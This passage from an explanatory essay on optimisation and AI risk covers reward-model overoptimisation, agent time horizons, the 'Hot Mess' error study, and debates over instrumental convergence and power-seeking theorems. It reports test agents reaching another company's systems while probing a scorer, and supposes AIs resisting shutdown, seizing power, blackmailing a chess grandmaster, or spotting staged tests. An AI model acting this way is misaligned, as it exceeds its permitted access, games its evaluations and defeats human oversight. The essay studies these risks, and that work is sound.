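| 8 | 26% | 74% | Green |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | Red |

The agent switches from green to red when k reaches nine, so the outsider can infer from the lamps, before anyone pulls the shackle, that the lock opens about nine times in ten. The outsider can use the same method for every other state and action, and so recover the whole map.

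If each bet covers m attempts, the theorem limits the error to:

error ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (m(1 − δ)) )

p is the true probability, and 1 − δ is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent guarantees. For the padlock, a perfect agent reveals p to within 0.095 with ten pulls and 0.03 with 100. An agent that guarantees only a tenth of the best possible success rate still reveals p to within 0.095 with 100 pulls. So agents that can handle long goals at all must contain a fairly accurate map, even if they usually fail.

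Rare events are an exception. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, the limit on the error for a perfect agent and 100 attempts is about 0.003, three times the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard and have almost no idea how often a rare accident happens.

The theorem also doesn't extend to agents that aim only at the next moment. To open a door right now, an agent needs to know which key is most likely to work, but not whether that key works 90% of the time or 20%. Richens and colleagues proved that no useful bounds on the probabilities can be worked out from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

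The method was tested on agents trained in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered map still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, and its average error fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act at random. The theorem applies to a random agent only if the agent guarantees more than half of the best possible success rate. Otherwise the agent could choose its lamp by tossing a coin, which wins half the time whatever the lock does and so reveals nothing about the lock. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

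The theorem is less surprising given these goals. To bet well on how often a lock will open, an agent must have, in some form, the probability that it opens. An office agent could be very useful without betting well on everything that might happen in an office. The theorem rules out an agent with broad, long-range competence and no forward map. To apply it to a given agent, someone must first establish that the agent has that competence. Real agents also act in a world with far too many states to list.

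Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might contain a model of its world without using it to plan. They also distinguish their theorem from the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite to claim that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. They say the older theorem establishes only that a certain kind of controller never acts at random. A controller that does the same thing in every situation would meet that condition without needing a model.

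Extracting an agent's forward map could help people check its plans in fields that the agent understands better than they do. They could use the map to work out for themselves where a plan would lead. Nobody has yet done this for an agent working in anything like the real world.

### Keeping the best of 1,024 answers

A simple way to add search to a language model is to sample many answers and keep the one that a scorer rates highest. Researchers call this *best-of-n*, where n is the number of answers. They measure its effect by how far it shifts the distribution of the model's output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the basis of Garrabrant's measure. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a limit on the shift:

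shift ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The result is in *nats*, units based on natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the best of 1,024 answers, the limit is 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits. The actual shift can be much smaller, and it is zero if the model gives the same answer every time.

Always picking an answer from the best 1,024th of the distribution would be worth 10 bits. Picking the best of 1,024 answers falls short of this because about 37% of the time, none of them is that good. Each doubling of the number of answers adds about one bit, so a shift of 20 bits would take nearly three million answers.

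The 8.6 bits measure how strongly the scorer affects the output, but whether the output gets better depends on the scorer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when the scorer is flawed. They couldn't afford to have people judge enough answers, so they used a large scoring model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller scorers to imitate it, which these did imperfectly. They then selected the answers that a small scorer rated highest and checked them with the large one.

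As they selected more strongly, the true score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the results fitted a simple formula:

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here, d is the square root of the shift in nats. The constant α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the scorer's flaws take over. The table uses made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β.

| Answers sampled | Largest shift, in bits | True gain |
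|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 8.6 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 14.4 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

Some loss is inevitable with any imperfect scorer. If half the variation in its scores is random noise, only about half the apparent gain is real. But this kind of noise would only slow the improvement, so it can't explain why the true score fell. Strong selection must also have favoured answers with faults that the small scorer rewarded. For example, a scorer that has learned to associate length with quality might choose rambling answers.

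Gao and colleagues also warn against using the shift to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, shifted the output much further than best-of-n for a similar gain. A model's output can also shift a good deal without its answers improving, as it would if the model switched from American to British spelling.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate scorer to exploit. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Removing the scorer therefore doesn't remove the problem, presumably because the preferences are still an incomplete record of what people want.

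Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the gain depends on the amount of feedback. They had a scorer with 70 billion parameters compare pairs of answers, and trained much smaller scorers on up to 300,000 of its verdicts. The gain grew roughly in proportion to:

√( the smaller of K and ln M )

K is the allowed shift, in nats, and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes roughly ln M, further selection brings no more real improvement and may do harm. More comparisons raise the limit on real improvement very slowly. Someone who started with 1,000 would need about a trillion to double it.

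This would severely limit a steering system whose scorer had learned from human ratings, but it needn't apply to an agent that gets new feedback on every attempt, for example from a program's tests or a proof checker. However, tests are also imperfect measures of what people want, and a capable agent may investigate the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested reached another company's systems, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

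### Long tasks and a small shop

METR also measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth but hardly changed the trend. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In June it got three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. These tasks therefore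 can't be used to measure how much further the newest agents have advanced.

The horizon is also a limited measure because most of the tasks involve software and have a clear test of success. They resemble the cases in which an agent can try something, check it and undo it. A success rate of one half would be too low for most jobs. On tasks within the horizon, an informed outsider with the same tools may find it hard to improve on the agent's choices, especially in the time the agent takes. On much longer tasks, a skilled person would probably still choose better.

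Running a shop is a different kind of test, because a bad decision one week leaves less money for the next. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people moved the goods. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money.

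Any competent shopkeeper would have done better, so Claude clearly failed the stand-in test. It could have explained what profit was and calculated the margin on the drinks at once, but it did not routinely check each decision against the outcome it was meant to produce. Anthropic reported better results later that year, with newer models and better tools, though customers could still talk the agent into bad deals. Both trials used models that are now well out of date, so they are a poor guide to how much money an agent could make today.

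### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Claude's mistakes in the shop could have come from consistently pursuing a goal other than profit, such as pleasing customers, or from decisions that varied without any pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of error is more common and how this changes as models reason for longer.

They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

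error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its results differ from one another. Suppose a shop needs 100 boxes. One agent orders 110 every time, so its squared error is 100, all from bias. Another orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its squared error is also 100, but its average order is right, so all of the error comes from variance. The team calls the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, the team used a related formula based on probabilities.

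Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On all of these tasks, errors were more random when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, which might explain this result. The team therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the longer attempts had a much larger share of random error.

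The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random as those of the smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained networks to imitate a simple optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

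Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about goals that people specify badly during training, since a model could pursue those consistently.

The paper drew strong criticism on LessWrong. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the share of error that is random doesn't indicate how much error there is. A model that almost never failed could have a share close to 1 if its few failures were random, and it might still be far better than people at achieving its goals. Conversely, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that a small network that misses its target because it lacks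 capability is a poor model of an AI with the wrong aims.

In the discussion under the post, members of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They revised the wording but defended the findings. They think a model's secret pursuit of its own goal would show up as bias, because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. They also expect measured trends to be a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments.

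The first reply seems too confident. A model that pursued its own goal only on the rare occasions when it could succeed might never do so in 30 attempts at the same exam question. A steady goal can also produce varied behaviour, as with the driver who keeps changing the route to the airport. This matters most for the open-ended safety questions, where the team measured how much the answers' text varied. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests the program passed, which is much closer to measuring an outcome.

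*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. A short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, whereas longer arguments can support more. If so, longer attempts would lead to more varied answers because of the nature of the question, regardless of who was reasoning. The link between length and randomness would still be real, but it would be weak evidence that models lose track of their goals. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the link but argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

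The results may also make randomness less reassuring when judging capability. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Repetition helps even more if someone can check the outcome. An agent that succeeds half the time, with independent failures, has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, while one that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from retrying. Random errors are therefore easier to remove than consistent ones by adding search and a good scorer, as in a steering system. This works for software repairs, but much less well for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or selling stock at a loss.

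## Does skill at finding means make an optimiser dangerous?

An agent that makes fewer mistakes is more likely to achieve its aim, which is good if the aim is to repair a program but bad if it is to empty someone's bank account. Some researchers nevertheless think that enough skill would make an AI dangerous with almost any aim people might try to give it.

### Five premises

The argument goes roughly like this, with a note after each premise on whether it concerns skill or goals:

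1. Very few of the available choices lead to a hard outcome, such as a cure for cancer (skill).
2. Finding one of them in a complicated world takes a general model of that world and a general ability to search it (skill).
3. The same machinery works equally well for other ends (skill).
4. For most ends, effective plans include gaining resources and avoiding interference (skill, since it concerns which means work).
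5. Nobody can yet reliably set the ends that such a system pursues (goals).

If all five premises are true, a system that can achieve hard outcomes may well gather resources and resist interference to pursue something nobody asked for. Most of these premises appear in Yudkowsky's September 2021 replies to Ngo. He tailored those replies to Ngo's questions and asked people not to present any of them as his main argument.

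*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith adds that people will have strong incentives to build such systems by 2070, and that the systems' pursuit of power will grow until humanity has lost control altogether. These steps matter because a system could gather resources without gathering enough to threaten anyone.

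Even when few choices lead to the desired outcome, finding one doesn't necessarily require intelligence. Bitcoin miners can use trial and error, without any model of the world, because each attempt takes almost no time. A trial of a cancer drug takes years, so most of the search for an effective drug has to happen in a model.

Even then, the model may not have to be general. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system, predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Yudkowsky admitted he could not have predicted that it would arrive by 2021, with general intelligence well below a human's. Ngo asked how protein folding differs from designing tiny machines that assemble themselves into a computer. Yudkowsky replied that if the two weren't different in kind, people could perhaps do the second safely with a successor to AlphaFold. He didn't believe they could, and thought that anyone who knew why no system could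 design such machines yet would see the difference. The lack of such a system is a reason to expect that some ability is missing, but that ability might also be narrow.

Yudkowsky supported the third premise with an analogy in which anyone who learns to drive a red car can also drive a blue one. He allowed that a driver who could drive only red cars could exist, but he expected the first red-car driver that training produced to be able to drive both. His other example was that people fly into space with abilities that evolved for other purposes, although natural selection never rewarded anyone for doing so.

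The analogy between pursuing different goals and driving red and blue cars is persuasive because a car's colour doesn't change the skill needed to drive it. Designing a drug and deceiving a regulator might be that similar, or only as similar as driving and sailing. AlphaZero had to learn chess and Go separately, which suggests that skill at one task may not carry over to another. Skill carries over more easily in today's language-model agents, since a user can redirect them with a sentence.

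The fourth premise is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different ends would find the same means useful. An orchid breeder and a chess federation have different goals, but both would benefit from having more money and staying open. Soares's harmless pancreases would also benefit from more resources, but they have no way of looking for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed in 2012 that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

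Thorstad doubts that agents will seek power just because it would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Most people who pursue money don't want to rule the world. The argument works only if agents want power enough to disempower humanity for it, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

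So the answer depends heavily on the premise about goals. Ngo suggested that training an AI on enough examples of obedience might make obedience about as strong in it as the survival instinct is in humans. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. He said that optimising hard for one thing tends to produce a desire for something that merely went along with it, as when selection for genetic fitness led humans to want sugar and sex. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them pursue it. An AI trained on human writing does have a concept of obedience. That is a real difference, though an agent can understand a concept without caring about it.

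Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, accepted much of what Yudkowsky said about skill. He agreed that planning from outcomes is frightening, but only if it serves a bad goal, and he thought there was a fair chance it would serve a good enough goal without much special effort.

### Danger in the plan itself

Another version of the argument doesn't depend on the system acting. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a 2022 post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, paraphrases a conversation with Wentworth, who imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Almost all of them fail. Most of those that might work involve gaining resources, he says, and most ways of gaining resources are bad for people. Human values are complicated, so a plan that respects them has to get many details right.

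None of the systems in this list has desires, but an *oracle*, a machine that only answers questions, would probably give a harmful plan if it chose one based only on whether it would work.

Raemon saw two difficulties with having a researcher read the plans and throw out the harmful ones. The researcher may be unable to tell which plans are harmful, and may have to read a huge number before reaching a good one. If one working plan in a million is acceptable, someone who reads 100 working plans at random has about one chance in 10,000 of finding an acceptable one. The search has to supply roughly 20 bits of selection for acceptable plans, so somebody has to build a good account of "acceptable" into it. Wentworth thought that the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", and that people mistakenly look for it in an AI that makes decisions.

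The word "most" is the weak point, because an oracle trained on human writing wouldn't pick at random from all possible plans. By default, it would favour the kinds of plans that people write down, and cancer researchers seldom write plans that involve seizing a country. Wentworth could answer that plans of this kind haven't yet cured most cancers, so an oracle that succeeds must look beyond them. But a successful plan might differ from these only by a few unusual experiments that nobody has thought of.

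In 2021 Yudkowsky suggested a similar picture to Ngo, in which an AI that maximises paperclips is a faulty, mindless time machine that emits whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any strong enough search will find it. He acknowledged that the time machine is much more powerful than any intelligence. For example, it could pick a winning lottery ticket, which a superintelligence couldn't do without rigging the draw.

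A thought experiment that LessWrong readers discussed in 2022 suggests how a system that isn't an agent could produce one. Someone asks a language model, which only continues text, for a way to get many paperclips. One very effective answer is a short program that repeatedly prompts the same model for the next step and carries it out. The model could give this answer without having a goal of creating an agent, because agents get things done and a good search for ways of getting things done is likely to find one. Programmers now run language models in such loops every day.

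### One history

Soares described powerful optimisers as funnelling history towards particular outcomes. A commenter on the 2021 debate asked what this could mean, since history happens only once and the alternatives exist only in somebody's model. That model might be an observer's or the optimiser's.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replied with the example of a funnel. Someone who finds water in a narrow-necked jar, and none on the table around it, can suspect that somebody used a funnel, even though the water took only one path. Yudkowsky compared the question to one about entropy, since physicists call a gas disordered even though its molecules are in just one arrangement at any moment.

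The commenter then proposed two terms. An *outcome pump* is anything that reliably brings about an outcome, judged by the observer's alternatives. A *consequentialist* chooses its actions by their expected results, and so has alternatives of its own. Yudkowsky wanted to set consequentialists aside and study powerful outcome pumps first, because he thought people should understand work before engines. The commenter suspected that physicists had learned what work is by studying engines.

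The engine seems important for judging danger. The commenter pointed out that a fire is an outcome pump of a sort. It reliably turns forests into ash, but it can't work out how to stop a fire brigade, and we can be confident of this only because we know how fires work. History happens only once, but an observer can restart many systems from different positions, as Flint's definition requires, and check whether they still reach the same result, though nobody could do this with an AI that had taken over the world.

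### Planners that only plan

Ngo suggested several ways to use a skilled planner safely. In November 2021 Shah summarised these suggestions and Yudkowsky's answers to them, and Yudkowsky then corrected part of Shah's summary of his answers.

| Proposal | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Build AIs that do narrow work, such as research on AI safety | Research good enough to save the world is dangerous work, however the AI does it |
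| Build AIs that describe plans but leave people to carry them out | This is no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world |
| Constrain how the AI reasons | This is possible but tends to weaken the planning, and the first very capable AIs probably won't be like that |
| Have the AI aim for plans with certain properties, such as deference to a person | The same answer applies |

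Soares remarked that describing a plan for people to carry out is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a system that describes plans is only one line of code away from an agent. Ngo then suggested letting the system give only a short, general description. Yudkowsky answered that a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is perfectly safe because nobody had to search for the plan. He would judge a plan's danger by how hard it was to find. In November he added that a design for tiny machines could run to megabytes of instructions that no human could check.

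Limiting the length of the planner's answer does restrict what it can choose. If it may answer only yes or no, it has one bit of choice, however long it thinks. If it may write a megabyte, it has about eight million bits. But the limit doesn't restrict what people do with the answer, so even one bit can be dangerous if the question is whether to launch a missile.

Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the engineering and 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky replied that a system capable of such engineering would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. Time seems the wrong measure here, because the system might need only seconds to come up with a single bad idea.

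Ngo also hoped for AIs that could run experiments for hours or days but would forget what they were doing over a month, because nothing in their training had rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky thought such limits were sensible precautions but would not make the problem safe. He recalled a language model that had trained on passages of around 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could still handle about 4,000. Commercial pressure has since worked against this precaution, as companies compete to build agents that can finish longer tasks. METR's lengthening time horizons show this trend.

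Shah took a middle position, that proposals like these don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes deadly. For instance, if people carry out an AI's plans, a deadly plan must be complicated enough that they don't see where it leads. AIs too weak to produce such a plan might already be able to do what is needed to prevent a catastrophe. Shah traced part of the disagreement to different expectations about progress. He expected an AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from rules of thumb to real planning.

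### From chess to the galaxy

Chess programs find means to an end better than any person does, and they have harmed nobody. A comment on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, apparently by Ngo, turns this into a test of Wentworth's argument. It replaces "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks, including these:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
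- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers
- found a billion-dollar company
- take over the United States
- take over the galaxy

The commenter was willing to accept the argument for the galaxy. It clearly fails for chess, and he thought it probably fails for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis too. The argument is worded the same way in every case, so we can't tell from the argument alone whether it holds for a cure for cancer.

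Someone replied that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while running a company involves dealing with customers, competitors and laws. Another reply was that an AI able to outwit competitors in an established industry is close to realising that it could outwit humans in general. The objector still asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

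Others replied that a chess program is safe only because it can choose only legal moves. An oracle that could suggest any means of winning might tell its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that the oracle knew about his affair, and would lose on purpose.

The objector agreed that a highly capable agent would do undesirable things when given almost any task. He asked whether the *first* AI able to do a particular task would have to be that kind of agent. He compared this to asking whether the first animals to take over the world had already solved the Riemann hypothesis. They hadn't, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics, and an AI could have the opposite strengths.

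This is a good objection, and the premises about skill don't answer it. Whether useful but harmless systems arrive before dangerous ones depends largely on what companies train. A company that sold only theorem-provers would test Ngo's hope. But the leading companies have trained general agents to do office work and write software, and in July 2026 some of these agents reached another company's systems during tests.

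### Counting goals

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the player, in some order. There are six possible orders:

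| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Live |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Live |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Live |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Live |

Living is best in four of the six possible orders because two outcomes involve living and only one involves being shut down. With one shutdown outcome and 999 others, all worth different amounts, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 orders.

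This still holds if the player picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5, instead of picking the best one. In the two orders where death is worth 0, it always lives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both qualify, so it lives half the time. No order makes it more likely to die than to live.

The theorem requires the system to be *retargetable*, in a sense close to Flint's. Whenever its settings lead it to choose from the smaller set of outcomes, someone can swap those settings around to make it choose from the larger set. If there are n such swaps, and they never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, n is two, because someone can swap the value of death with that of either the cherry or the apple. A system that chose death whatever its settings would not be retargetable.

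In this framework, power means roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes, which is why staying alive counts as seeking it. Reaching them takes some competence, since a Pac-Man that moves at random will soon run into a ghost, however many outcomes it could reach by surviving. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will also be more retargetable, and will eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. If so, the flexibility that makes general AI agents useful would also make them more likely to seek power.

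### What the count leaves out

The theorem compares numbers of possible goal settings, but nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling them. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help, insult, mug or murder an old lady. Most ways of shuffling its values would make it prefer one of the other options to helping, but this gives no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to attack her.

The result also depends on how someone lists the outcomes, much as the padlock's score depended on whether its dials had unused letters. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. An earlier theorem, which Turner proved with other colleagues in 2021, then implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland. Similarly, if death in Pac-Man leads to ten different afterlives and there are still only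 two fruits, dying is best in 83% of orders.

A sophisticated agent might see that the states in Dreamland are similar and treat them as one. But in that case, Thorstad argues, the number of states was never a good guide to whether the agent would avoid shutdown. And if most agents would enter Dreamland, their designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

Thorstad makes a similar point about a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In their example, the universe is made of regions full of bits. An agent can destroy an unspent bit in one region to gain a unit of energy, then use that energy to restore a spent bit in another. Suppose it values each unspent bit at 1 in the region where humans live and at 2 elsewhere. Each transfer out of the human region then gains it a point, so it uses up every unspent bit there. Thorstad accepts the mathematics, but the weights come from outside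 the model, presumably from the designers. If they gave the human region the larger weight, the agent would move resources into it.

He also suggests that designers could have an agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and rule out any act whose probability falls below some threshold. This would probably help, but the estimate would be another imperfect scorer, and Gao and colleagues found that strong selection ends up favouring options that such a scorer overrates. An agent that considered millions of plans might settle on one that only looked acceptable.

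Thorstad further objects that the AIs in these models are wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp why they shouldn't. Existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, though making such judgements doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Thorstad says that people who expect superintelligent agents to lack moral motivation should argue for that view instead of assuming it.

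Even an agent that values keeping its options open may have no reason to seize control. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, the agent favours only a few kinds of means, such as preserving options and leaving less to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

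Thorstad seems largely right that the theorems give little direct support to predictions of catastrophe. But they show that if people set goals carelessly, few of those goals will be best served by being switched off. We have to study real systems to learn how much care is enough and whether training can deliver it. Turner and Tadepalli themselves warn that a trained system may not pursue the reward used to train it. Turner wrote in 2024 that he had become less gloomy about the technical problem, and that most of the risk he still saw came from people misusing AI.

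### The dispute over current models

Yudkowsky and Soares made the pessimistic case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AIs instead of designing them part by part, so they can't choose what goals the AIs end up with.

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the claim that training will inevitably make AIs seek power. He thought the claim relies on a loose argument about incentives that is mistaken for a proof, and on the assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers find models to be psychologically messier than that, with a range of human-like motives picked up from their training text. He still considered the danger real, partly because that text includes many stories in which machines rebel.

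Amodei mainly disputes what AIs will aim at, and his argument hardly challenges the premises about skill. Mixed motives offer some protection, because one motive can stop an agent from using means that would serve another, as when Thorstad doesn't rob banks. But some humans seize power despite their mixed motives. Training that rewards results could also strengthen whichever motives produce results and weaken the rest. Amodei has a financial interest in the answer, since his company sells these models.

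Carlsmith, who now also works at Anthropic, responded to the book's claim that AIs will have alien motives. He argued that an AI with such motives could still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter. This standard is much less demanding, because developers wouldn't need to give an AI goals that would turn out well if pursued without limit, as long as it didn't seize power when it had the chance.

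They would still have to know this in advance. Developers can stage a situation in which an AI seems to have a chance to seize power, but a capable AI might notice that it is a test. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave a closely related reason for his pessimism, that people would have to get certain dangerous things right on the first try.
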